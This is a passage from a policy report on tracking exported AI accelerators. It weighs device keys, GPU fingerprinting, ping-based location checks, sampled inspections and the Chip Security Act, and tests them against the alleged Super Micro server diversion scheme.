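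5. The verifier uses the public attestation key to check the signature on the report, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The verifier compares the hashes in the report with the values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver.

A registry would add a last step, comparing the GPU's identity certificate with the one in the entry for 7F31. It should use the identity certificate rather than the attestation certificate because the identity key is permanent. The GPU derives its attestation key partly from measurements of its firmware, so that key may change after an update.

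If every check succeeds, the auditor knows that something with 7F31's key answered this challenge. The auditor still doesn't know who owns the chip or where it is. An operator could forward the challenge to a GPU in another country and return that GPU's answer. The auditor also has to trust NVIDIA, which could certify chips that it never declared to the registry.

An auditor can check an attestation report without asking NVIDIA to judge it, because NVIDIA publishes its certificates through a public web service and its verification software can run on the auditor's own computer. But the auditor still relies on NVIDIA for revocation data and reference values, and cannot inspect much of the design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) found that NVIDIA's patents and one of its conference talks name different internal processors as the source of the report.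 They think the difference does not affect security, but it shows how little outsiders can confirm about the hardware.

Someone with physical access to a chip can sometimes extract its secret key. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that the system is not designed to resist. Gu, Valdez and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to ruin the chip. Each GPU also has its own key, so a smuggler using this method to hide the removal of 1,000 GPUs would have to extract 1,000 keys. Key theft is therefore probably a smaller problem for a registry than an owner's refusal to answer challenges.

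Operators can easily refuse attestation at present because it is voluntary. NVIDIA offers a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that could do much of a registry's checking. The data-centre operator installs a small program on each server, and the service then verifies the GPUs daily or on demand. However, it supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not the older H100 and H200, and an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. Unless a licence or sales contract required regular responses, a missing response would not show whether the GPU was in China, broken, idle or waiting in a warehouse.

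Other chipmakers use factory keys mainly to prove origin. Erik Wood of the German chipmaker Infineon says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the company inserts a key at its factory so a customer can confirm that a chip is genuine without seeing its paperwork. In 2020 Infineon considered programming and testing chips in secure rooms at a subcontractor's plant, but this would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. The added cost matters much less for accelerators, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so a registry could reasonably ask for both a factory key and a secure room to install it in.

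### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

Two chips of the same design always have small physical differences. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that turns these differences into a response. One common type uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, in a pattern that varies from chip to chip. Another compares how quickly signals travel along two paths that should be equally fast. The manufacturer does not choose a chip's response and has no practical way to build a second chip that gives the same one.

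There are two main ways to use a PUF. The manufacturer can send each chip a set of challenges before sale and record the responses, so that a checker can repeat one later. Or the chip can use its own response to recreate a secret key whenever it starts, so that it stores no key while it is off. A purpose-built PUF has to be designed into the chip, so it cannot help with accelerators already in use.

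Tee and Happel (2026) look for similar differences in ordinary GPUs, using only software, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They want to use these differences instead of device keys in location checks, because a thief who extracted a key could leave a decoy to answer in the GPU's place. The general technique comes from research on web tracking. *LockedApart* (Laor and Oren) describes how an earlier method, DrawnApart, identified a visitor's GPU from small graphics tests that a website could run.

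Tee and Happel's test fingerprints a GPU by having its many parallel processing blocks race each other. On each block, one thread, or sequence of instructions, waits briefly, adds one to a counter that all the blocks share, and records the counter's previous value. That value shows how many other threads arrived first. The order of arrival differs between GPUs because manufacturing leaves small differences in their hardware. After many rounds, the software joins the recorded values into one long list, which is the fingerprint.

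A number called a seed sets the delays and the choice of threads, so a GPU has a different fingerprint for each seed. Without seeds, an owner could save a fingerprint at the first check, move the GPU elsewhere and send the saved copy at later checks.

Two runs on the same GPU with the same seed still differ slightly. To compare two fingerprints x and y, Tee and Happel add up the differences between them at each position:

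distance = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|

The study ran the test on 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs rented through a cloud provider, ten times per GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For every GPU and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and the other two as later checks, and the study repeated the analysis with other splits of the runs. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right GPU in 98.8% of single checks (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from two checks raised this to 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%). The study's headline figure of "up to 100%" comes from these paired checks on 24 GPUs.

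The experiment was easier than a registry's task. All 24 GPUs were in the database, and the software only had to choose the closest match, which exists even for an unregistered chip. A registry would need to decide whether a chip was close enough to the record it was claimed to match, and to know how often a different chip would pass. The 24 GPUs form 276 pairs from which to estimate that rate, while 20 million chips would form about 200 trillion. Tee and Happel expect that identifying more GPUs would require more measurements of each one.

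They also have yet to show that fingerprints stay the same after transport, after a restart or at different temperatures. The fingerprint of an H200 in a hot server room in Malaysia might not match the one recorded in a cool factory in Taiwan. They suggest correcting for such changes or recording each GPU under several conditions, which would make registration more work.

It is also unclear how hard the fingerprint is to fake. The method fails if someone can calculate the right response quickly enough without the GPU. NVIDIA does not publish the inner workings of its chips, so Tee and Happel developed the test by trial and error and cannot explain in detail why the race comes out as it does. This makes it hard to argue that nobody could predict the result. They propose having friendly attackers repeatedly try to break the method, and building a stock of different fingerprinting tests, some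 of which the checkers would keep in reserve.

Registration could take a long time because the manufacturer has to record every seed before the sale, and each seed can be used for only one check, since the owner could save the response. With eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, as in the experiment, weekly checks for five years would need 260 seeds and about 100 minutes of testing per GPU. Daily checks would need 1,825 seeds and nearly 12 hours. If 5 million accelerators a year were registered for daily checks, about 6,700 would be undergoing testing at any moment. Weekly or monthly checks seem more practical.

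Fingerprints are also harder to record on a ledger than device keys. A registry could publish a public key or a certificate, but the recorded fingerprints have to stay secret, because an owner who obtained them could answer future challenges without the GPU. Publishing a hash of each fingerprint would keep it secret, but a checker could not compare a new measurement with the hash, because repeated measurements differ slightly. Anchoring could still prove that nobody had altered the stored fingerprints since registration, though the checker would need access to the originals and would have to trust whoever kept them.

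### Servers and repairs

Data centres mostly buy accelerators inside servers, and a common design holds eight GPUs. The server's serial number belongs to its case or main board and would stay the same if someone removed all eight GPUs. A registry that listed only servers could therefore have a correct entry for every server even if the GPUs were gone.

Attestation can show what a running server contains. In NVIDIA's example for a Hopper server, the verifier sends one nonce to eight GPUs and another to the four switches that connect them. It checks the reports and confirms that the connections between the parts match the expected layout. NVIDIA returns one overall result and a separate result for each device, so a registry could compare each GPU with its entry.

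The verifier may also be able to tell whether the GPUs are in the same server. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in its attestation results, including optional identifiers for the links from each GPU to the switches. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has a matching field for the links from each switch to the GPUs. If the two lists agree, that is good evidence that the parts belong to one machine. This check would make it harder for an operator to combine answers from GPUs in several buildings.

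Network cards can also have identities, as GPUs and switches do. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, several of its network cards support attestation. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes one card on which customers can install their own certificates beside NVIDIA's. A server maker could use such a certificate to mark the card as part of a particular server, but a technician can remove a network card as easily as a GPU.

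Repairs make any list of a server's contents go out of date. Suppose one GPU in an eight-GPU server fails and a technician fits a spare. The server keeps its serial number, but only seven of its GPUs match the registry. Unless someone records the repair, an auditor cannot distinguish it from a theft. If 5% of GPUs needed replacement each year, about a third of eight-GPU servers would have different contents after twelve months.

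Balla and colleagues derive a device's identifier from the identifiers of its parts, so the server would need a new identifier after every repair. It would be simpler for an export-control registry to give the server a permanent number and each GPU its own entry, with the dates it was installed in the server and removed.

A failed GPU usually cannot answer a challenge, so the registry has to rely on its printed label. An owner could therefore pass off a working GPU as a failed one by moving its label to a piece of real scrap. If the working GPU later answered a challenge, that would clearly contradict the reported failure, but a buyer in China would have little reason to let it answer.

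Maarten Bron of Keysight, a test-equipment company, warns in the Semiconductor Engineering article that someone who recovered the identifiers and keys from discarded hardware could in theory make another processor pass for it. NVIDIA could reduce this risk by revoking a GPU's certificate when its owner reports it destroyed. Any device that used the old identity would then fail the verifier's revocation check. If the report was false, revocation would not stop the original GPU from working.

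Some repairs leave the GPU in place but change what it reports. NVIDIA can fix certain Hopper GPUs by programming fuses to permanently switch off a faulty channel to their high-bandwidth memory. This changes the measurements in the attestation report, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognise the new values, so genuine GPUs have failed attestation after a routine repair. A registry operator who treated every failure as a sign of diversion would have accused their owners unfairly. It would be better to record the identity check separately from the comparison of measurements, and to open an investigation only when the identity is wrong or missing.

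## How would the registry learn that a chip has moved?

The entry for unit 7F31 stays the same until someone submits a new event. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys the server that holds the chip and signs for it. The registry will list the chip in Malaysia for years, even if the chip leaves for China a week later. Anyone who checked the chip could use its device key to verify its identity, but the key does not send an alert when the chip moves. The owner is best placed to report a move, but an owner who is diverting chips has a strong reason not to.

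The registry therefore needs reports from someone other than the owner. BIS already gets some from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to overseas buyers, according to Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. These sources have led to indictments, but they rarely provide information about a particular chip. In *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that once chips are overseas, BIS does not know which ones to investigate first.

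### Five ways to check a location

In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five categories of location check against four criteria. They asked whether each was verifiable (someone other than the owner can confirm the result), accurate (the result is close enough to the truth), secure (the result is hard to fake) and repeatable (the checker can do it again later). Only physical inspections and one kind of geolocation met all four.

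| Method | What a registry would learn | CSET's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector found the chip at this address | Meets all four criteria |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner could send in the chip when asked | Not secure enough |
| Video inspection | A camera showed the chip, apparently at this address | Not secure enough |
| Inventory management tool | Software at the site listed the chip | Not secure enough |
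| Geolocation by GPS | A receiver calculated this position from satellite signals | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation by network topology | The chip was connected to these networks | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation by ping | The chip answered too quickly to be further away than this | Meets all four criteria |

Some of the rejected methods were also not accurate or verifiable enough. An owner who posts a chip to an inspector could have kept it anywhere beforehand. GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A network address may belong to a relay in another country.

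CSET then compared the costs of the two methods that passed. Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. This result is strong within the model, but the number of scenarios doesn't show whether the assumptions were realistic, because nobody has yet run either method across a large fleet of exported chips and counted what it missed.

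The ranking is plausible because inspection costs grow with each visit, while one firmware update can cover many chips. Research cited by Transformer suggests that the update needed for pings might cost less than $1 million to roll out. Spread over 5 million accelerators, $1 million would be 20 cents each, excluding the cost of running the servers and following up suspicious results. Inspectors have to travel to every site for each check. At an assumed $4,000 a visit, 250 visits would cost $1 million.

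CSET recommends that BIS let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. It also recommends inspections to supplement pings, especially once there is something to investigate. Feldgoise expects either method to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added expense would deter.

### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification estimates a chip's location from the time signals take to travel between it and trusted servers, often called landmarks. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, found that this method is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls, and harder to falsify than GPS.

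A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its device key and returns it, and the landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ 300 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres

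Suppose that 7F31's owner has declared the chip to be in Johor Bahru, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark across the strait in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip is then no more than 1,200 kilometres from Singapore. It cannot be in China, because a reply from Hainan island, about 1,950 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables rarely run straight, so the chip is probably much closer than 1,200 kilometres. Using the fibre speed would lower the limit to 800 kilometres, but the speed of light is safer because a determined operator could send part of the signal by radio.

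The nearer a data centre is to China, the faster the reply has to be. This table is based on having a landmark in the same city as the chip.

| City | Approximate distance to Hainan or mainland China | Reply must take less than |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,950 km | 13 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 5.5 ms |
| Hanoi | 135 km | 0.9 ms |

Even a chip in the next street may struggle to reply in under a millisecond, because the measured time includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature. Each millisecond of computing adds 150 kilometres to the distance limit unless the landmark can safely subtract it. If signing took 10 milliseconds and the landmark made no allowance for it, a chip that really was in Hanoi or Bangkok could never pass. A registry would need either a very fast signing procedure or a good measurement of the shortest time in which that model of chip can sign.

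A quick reply can show that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply may only mean that the network was busy. If the Singapore landmark had waited 40 milliseconds for 7F31 to reply, the chip could have been anywhere within 6,000 kilometres, an area that includes Johor Bahru and nearly all of China. As Erich Grunewald of IAPS says in Transformer, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion only adds time. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap, an area that may be much smaller than any one circle.

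Pings also guard against forwarded challenges, which ordinary attestation cannot detect. If an operator in Johor Bahru passed the challenge to a GPU in Shenzhen, the signed answer would arrive too late to prove that the GPU was in Malaysia. The method depends on the key staying in the chip, which is why Tee and Happel want to replace keys with fingerprints.

A small team of data-centre security specialists has demonstrated ping-based geolocation on an H100 with off-the-shelf software, according to *The Chip Security Act* by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks. The team wrote the prototype in a few weeks. It is good evidence that existing chips can support location checks without new hardware, but much weaker evidence about how often chips that are where they should be would fail the check in a fleet of millions, or how much a well-funded smuggler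 could distort the results.

A registry could record each ping as a new type of event, with the landmark's location, the times of the challenge and the reply, and the chip's signature. The landmark would sign the event, so the owner would no longer be the only source of information after delivery. Weekly checks on 20 million chips would produce about 1.04 billion events a year, or 33 a second, compared with 60 million a year for the manufacture, sale and repair events described earlier. An hourly batch would hold about 119,000 events, and an inclusion proof would need 17 hashes instead of 13. The full records might take up 740 gigabytes a year, a modest amount for an organisation of any size.

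All this would give the registry a chip's rough location. If the cloud company in Johor Bahru sold its servers to a neighbour and left them in the same racks, every ping would look the same as before. The registry would still need the buyer and seller to report the sale, and a ping doesn't show who is renting the chip.

Critics see this as a fundamental weakness. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a GPU in Singapore could serve a US company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and that making sense of location data would need more infrastructure and international cooperation than now exists. The first point is right, and is a good reason to keep ownership records alongside the pings. The second seems too pessimistic about the narrower task of noticing that a chip has left Malaysia. Fist told Reuters that even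 a country-level location would let BIS tell which chips smugglers very probably do not have.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip can answer a ping only when it has power and a network connection, so it cannot answer from a crate, a warehouse, a broken server or a data centre that has not opened yet. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 IAPS report, Avellar notes that timing checks offer "limited visibility during shipping and warehousing", before anyone has installed the chips. Much diversion happens in that period. A reseller who sends unopened boxes to China may never switch on the chips.

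The same problem applies after installation. A smuggler who removes a working GPU from a data centre will not connect it to the landmark again, and a buyer in China can keep it off the public internet or block the messages. The registry will therefore usually receive no reply from a chip in China, and it has to decide when the lack of replies has become suspicious.

The registry could set deadlines, requiring an answer from each chip within, say, 90 days of delivery and once a week after that. If it raised an alert after two missed weekly checks, a chip that vanished just after a successful check would be missing for two weeks before the alert. A chip that vanished on the way to the data centre could be missing for 90 days. Shorter deadlines would reduce these gaps but produce more false alarms, since data centres open late and parts fail.

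False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that in a fleet of 100,000 chips, 1,000 have been diverted and 3,000 are off for ordinary reasons. If all the others respond, 4,000 chips will be flagged as missing, and three-quarters of those will be false alarms. That is still a large improvement on having to investigate all 100,000.

Investigators can also track hardware in transit. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes an August 2025 Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. The Reuters report, republished in Harapan Daily as *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, cites two people with direct knowledge, who said that the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation.

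The trade outlet I-Connect007 reported that five people in the server supply chain also knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro, two large server makers. Some trackers were about the size of a smartphone. Investigators commonly hid them in the packaging, and in one case in 2024 they put them inside the servers. Dell said it knew of no such government programme, NVIDIA said it does not install secret trackers in its products, and Super Micro would not discuss its security practices.

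A tracker works when the chip is off, so it covers the period that pings miss. But a tracker in the packaging no longer follows the chip once it is unpacked, and smugglers who know about the practice can search for the tracker. Investigators would also not want to record its position in a registry that the suspect could read. Trackers are therefore better suited to building a case against a known suspect than to keeping millions of registry entries up to date.

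Outsiders can occasionally detect a missing chip. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 NVIDIA B300 GPUs, which the US does not allow into China without a licence, through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that the 32 were among 4,724 NVIDIA GPUs at network addresses that appeared to be in China, and that the software showed each GPU's unique identifier to anyone who queried it.

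A registry would let an investigator look up those identifiers, which are otherwise of little use to the public, and learn who last signed for each chip. Lava warned that the traffic might only have passed through China on its way from machines elsewhere, and that the finding did not establish any breach of export controls. The monitoring software also doesn't sign its answers with a device key, so an identifier found this way is a reason to question the last recorded owner but falls well short of proof. Operators can close the leak by restricting access to the software, as Lava advised, so investigators cannot count on finding more chips this way.

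### Inspecting a random sample

An inspector can examine a chip that is switched off, but a full identity check needs power. Inspectors could not visit every chip, so they would check a random sample. If a share *d* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that *n* checks find that at least one is missing is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*, by the formula given earlier.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one diverted chip, inspectors must check enough chips that the probability of missing them all, (1 − *d*)^*n*, is at most 5%, where *d* is the share of chips diverted and *n* is the number checked. If 1% of chips are diverted, this takes 299 checks, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If 10% are diverted, it takes 29, and if 0.1% are diverted, it takes 2,995. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 checks are enough for 100,000 chips or for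 20 million.

The checks have to be random across chips, and chips are housed together in buildings, so an inspector cannot avoid travel by counting more chips per visit. Suppose that 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 1,000 sites, and that the 1,000 diverted chips are all the chips from ten of those sites. An inspector who visited three random sites and counted all 100 chips at each would have made 300 checks, but would have only about a 3% chance of picking one of those ten sites. To reach 95%, the inspector would have to visit about 258 sites, which is roughly the number of sites that 299 randomly chosen chips would fall in.

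Diversion is probably clustered in this way. In Epoch AI's database of alleged diversions, two cases account for about 90% of the computing power. Inspectors could find more diverted chips than they would through random visits by visiting new or little-known buyers more often. They would still need to make some visits to other buyers, because otherwise smugglers would learn to buy through established companies.

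The formula also fails if the owner knows which chips the inspector will ask for. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on the main US bill in this area, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner with a month's warning could borrow chips from another site or bring back some of the missing ones. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection does not depend on it. If the owner can always replace missing chips before the visit, the chance of finding one missing is close to zero however many the inspector checks.

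*AI Chip Smuggling*, from the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute (BISI), describes non-working replica servers being used to pass inspections after the real machines have gone. If inspectors recognise a replica only half the time, *d* in the formula halves, and they need 598 checks instead of 299. A challenge to the device key would expose a replica at once, so inspectors should insist on switching on the machines they select. An owner may also refuse entry to some buildings or claim that a selected server is away for repair. The registry has to count those cases as failed checks, because otherwise owners would refuse whenever a chip was missing.

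If inspectors find one chip missing in a sample of 299, they know something is wrong, but the 95% confidence interval for the true share of missing chips runs from about 0.01% to 1.9%. They would need a larger sample to estimate the total number missing, and an investigation to find out where the chips went.

Pings can make this sampling much more efficient. In the fleet of 100,000 chips with 4,000 silent ones, a quarter of the silent chips had been diverted. If inspectors drew only from those 4,000, they would need 11 checks instead of 299 for a 95% chance of finding a diverted chip. But if smugglers have learned to fake replies, their chips won't be among the silent ones, so inspectors should keep checking some of the chips that reply.

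Avellar recommends roughly this kind of layering, with timing checks first and a video call or visit if they show an anomaly. In a video inspection, an auditor directs someone to walk through the site with a camera. This costs less than a visit but is easier to stage, including with AI-generated video. CSET left video off its list of adequate methods because it considered video insufficiently secure. Avellar sets a lower standard, on the grounds that a check smugglers can evade may still be worthwhile if evading it costs them enough. The two positions are compatible if video calls are used only for minor anomalies and an inspector visits whenever the stakes are high.

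The IAPS report proposes additional checks on buyers before a sale, including searching company records for hidden links to restricted firms and comparing the declared use with the buyer's actual business. These checks could give a registry better information at the time of transfer, but Avellar notes that buyer screening cannot monitor anyone afterwards.

BIS may also not have the resources to carry out the inspections itself. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal 2027, which Avellar expects would still not be enough. The report suggests that exporters or independent auditors accredited by BIS could do some of the work, although no accreditation system exists yet. Independent auditors would be better for a registry, because exporters would be reporting on their own customers.

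### Records that outlast a move

The closest things to a working chip registry come from confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. That protection is weaker against someone who can open the machine and attach equipment to it, so customers want to know that a processor is in a properly guarded data centre. The Proof of Cloud alliance, a group of confidential computing companies, links each processor's identity to the facility that houses it. Google has a registry of the host machines in its confidential cloud. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are signed statements about who owns a particular machine.

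All three link a hardware identity to a fact that the hardware cannot establish. A processor can sign a challenge, but it cannot detect whose building it is in. Someone has to check that and vouch for it, so the record is only as current as the last check.

Suppose an auditor visits a data centre in January, confirms that a certain processor is there, and signs an entry saying so. In March the operator sells the machine, and the new owner installs it in a garage. In April a customer challenges the processor, which gives a valid answer because it still has the same key. The customer looks up the identity, finds the January entry with the auditor's valid signature, and wrongly concludes that the machine is in a guarded data centre, even though every cryptographic check has succeeded.

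Anchoring the entry to a blockchain would make no difference, because the entry was true in January and nobody has altered it since. An ownership record can also mislead while remaining accurate, because the owner may move the machine to another country.

It would help if entries expired after 90 days unless someone repeated the check. After a January visit, the registry would then stop listing the chip in the garage as being in a data centre by April at the latest. The operator could also withdraw the entry at the sale, though a dishonest operator would not. A ping is the most useful addition because it tests the recorded location when the customer asks, although it could not tell a data centre from a garage in the same town.

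A cloud company that sells confidential computing has good reason to keep such records accurate, because its customers are paying for them. Some of those listed in an export-control registry may not have the same incentive. For accelerators, it would be sensible to show the date of the last independent check beside every location, and to treat the location as unknown if that date is old.

### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's own tracking

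Congress may soon require some of these checks. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. The text Rehman quotes would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country of concern, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible when the act becomes law. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

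On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the bill had cleared its last obstacle before inclusion in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* says that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to attach it, as House and Senate leaders already had. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. If the act became law that month with the March deadline intact, the requirement could arrive as late as December 2027.

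The act would leave the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. The options include on-site audits, company declarations and pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland's summary of the latest version mentions location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET found inventory tools insufficiently secure, so the department could satisfy the act with a method that an operator can fool. The registry would then receive regular reports of little value.

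The committee's text also seems not to cover some older hardware. It applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so it might not cover a chip already in Malaysia until its owner next re-exported or transferred it. The H100 demonstration suggests that many such chips could answer pings after a software update, but their owners would need a reason to install it.

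The chip industry has opposed the bill on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives said privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America. Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request for comment, so he is the only source for the claim. It is plausible because NVIDIA had already built something similar.

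NVIDIA has also objected to back doors and kill switches, which could let an outsider disable a customer's chips. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill's text does not require any mechanism that would hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. A ping doesn't require such a mechanism, since the chip only signs a number. But Foster intends to go further in 2027, with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect.

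NVIDIA already offers a location tool in Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service that can also verify device keys. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the feature before its release. The operator installs a program that exchanges messages with NVIDIA's servers, and the delays indicate roughly where the chips are. This resembles the ping method, with NVIDIA owning the landmarks. The service was voluntary when NVIDIA announced it in December 2025. By November 2026, NVIDIA reportedly required it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status and the preferred access to chips that comes with it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software.

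NVIDIA extended the requirement on 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress about diversion. Some cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI computing will have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have and where the chips are, for audits by the Commerce Department. NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The cloud companies will find it harder to excuse a missing reply, because they can no longer opt out.

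The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far, fewer than the roughly 157,000 chips that Epoch AI counted as diverted in 2024 and 2025, based on indictments and press investigations. The new requirement applies to specialised cloud companies, so it may not cover a distributor, a university or a shell company that buys servers and never opens a data centre. Fleet Intelligence also cannot verify the device keys of the older H100 and H200, which make up much of the stock already abroad. For those chips, and for any still in their boxes, a registry would still depend on inspectors and on what owners chose to report.

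## Which known smuggling schemes would a registry have exposed?

Recent court cases describe several diversion schemes in enough detail to check them against a hypothetical registry. Suppose a registry had covered every accelerator since 2023, and had required both sides to sign for each sale and the final buyer to record an installation within 90 days of delivery. The simplest version, a plain ledger, would contain only these signed statements. A better version would add device-key checks, in which inspectors switch on the chips they visit and challenge them. The most demanding version would also use pings, due 90 days after delivery and then weekly, as suggested earlier.

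This comparison favors the registry, because smugglers who knew about it would have changed their methods. It also covers only schemes that somebody noticed. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but most of the details below are still allegations.

### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The paperwork named Company-1 as the end user, but a logistics firm allegedly repacked servers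 in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million of servers allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that a court filing showed on 9 October 2026 that Sun had pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it.

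A plain ledger would have shown nothing wrong with these sales. Super Micro would have signed as the sender and Company-1 as the receiver, and both signatures would have been genuine. The installation entries might have been missing, but Company-1 could have faked them. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment, Chang helped produce false leases to make Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space.

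The total would have been harder to explain. A purchase order in another case lists an H100 server at about $280,000. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 8,900 servers, or 71,000 GPUs if each server holds eight. At 700 watts each, the GPUs alone would need about 50 megawatts. The figure is rough because Company-1 also bought newer models, but a site that size has a grid connection and an electricity bill. BIS could have asked the power company about both, which is a better test than reading a lease.

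Super Micro could see the total of Company-1's purchases without a registry. As the purchases grew, its compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, and Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. A registry would have helped by showing the same total to BIS, whose decisions the defendants could not overrule.

Super Micro's auditors visited a warehouse in August 2025, and the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases that December. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. Before the December inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers to replicas and their boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded them. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro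 contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

A plain ledger could have made this deception more convincing. An inspector who scanned the stickers might have found every number listed under Company-1's name, and could then have signed an entry confirming that the servers were there, which would have put a permanent, official false record in the registry. The replicas carried the same numbers as real servers, but someone would have had to read both copies to notice. A repair request from China could have supplied the other copy, but NVIDIA told The Wire China that it does not support or repair restricted products, so owners there have little reason to ask.

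A device-key check in August would have exposed the replicas, and testing one server would have been enough if all those on display were replicas. But by then the servers from the spring had been gone for about three months.

Location checks could have raised the alarm before the $510 million in shipments began in late April 2025. By then, any server delivered before late January and sent straight to China would have missed its 90-day deadline. The missing replies would have justified an early inspection but would not have proved diversion, because Company-1 could have said the servers were in storage until a data centre opened.

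### Hao Global and the New York warehouses

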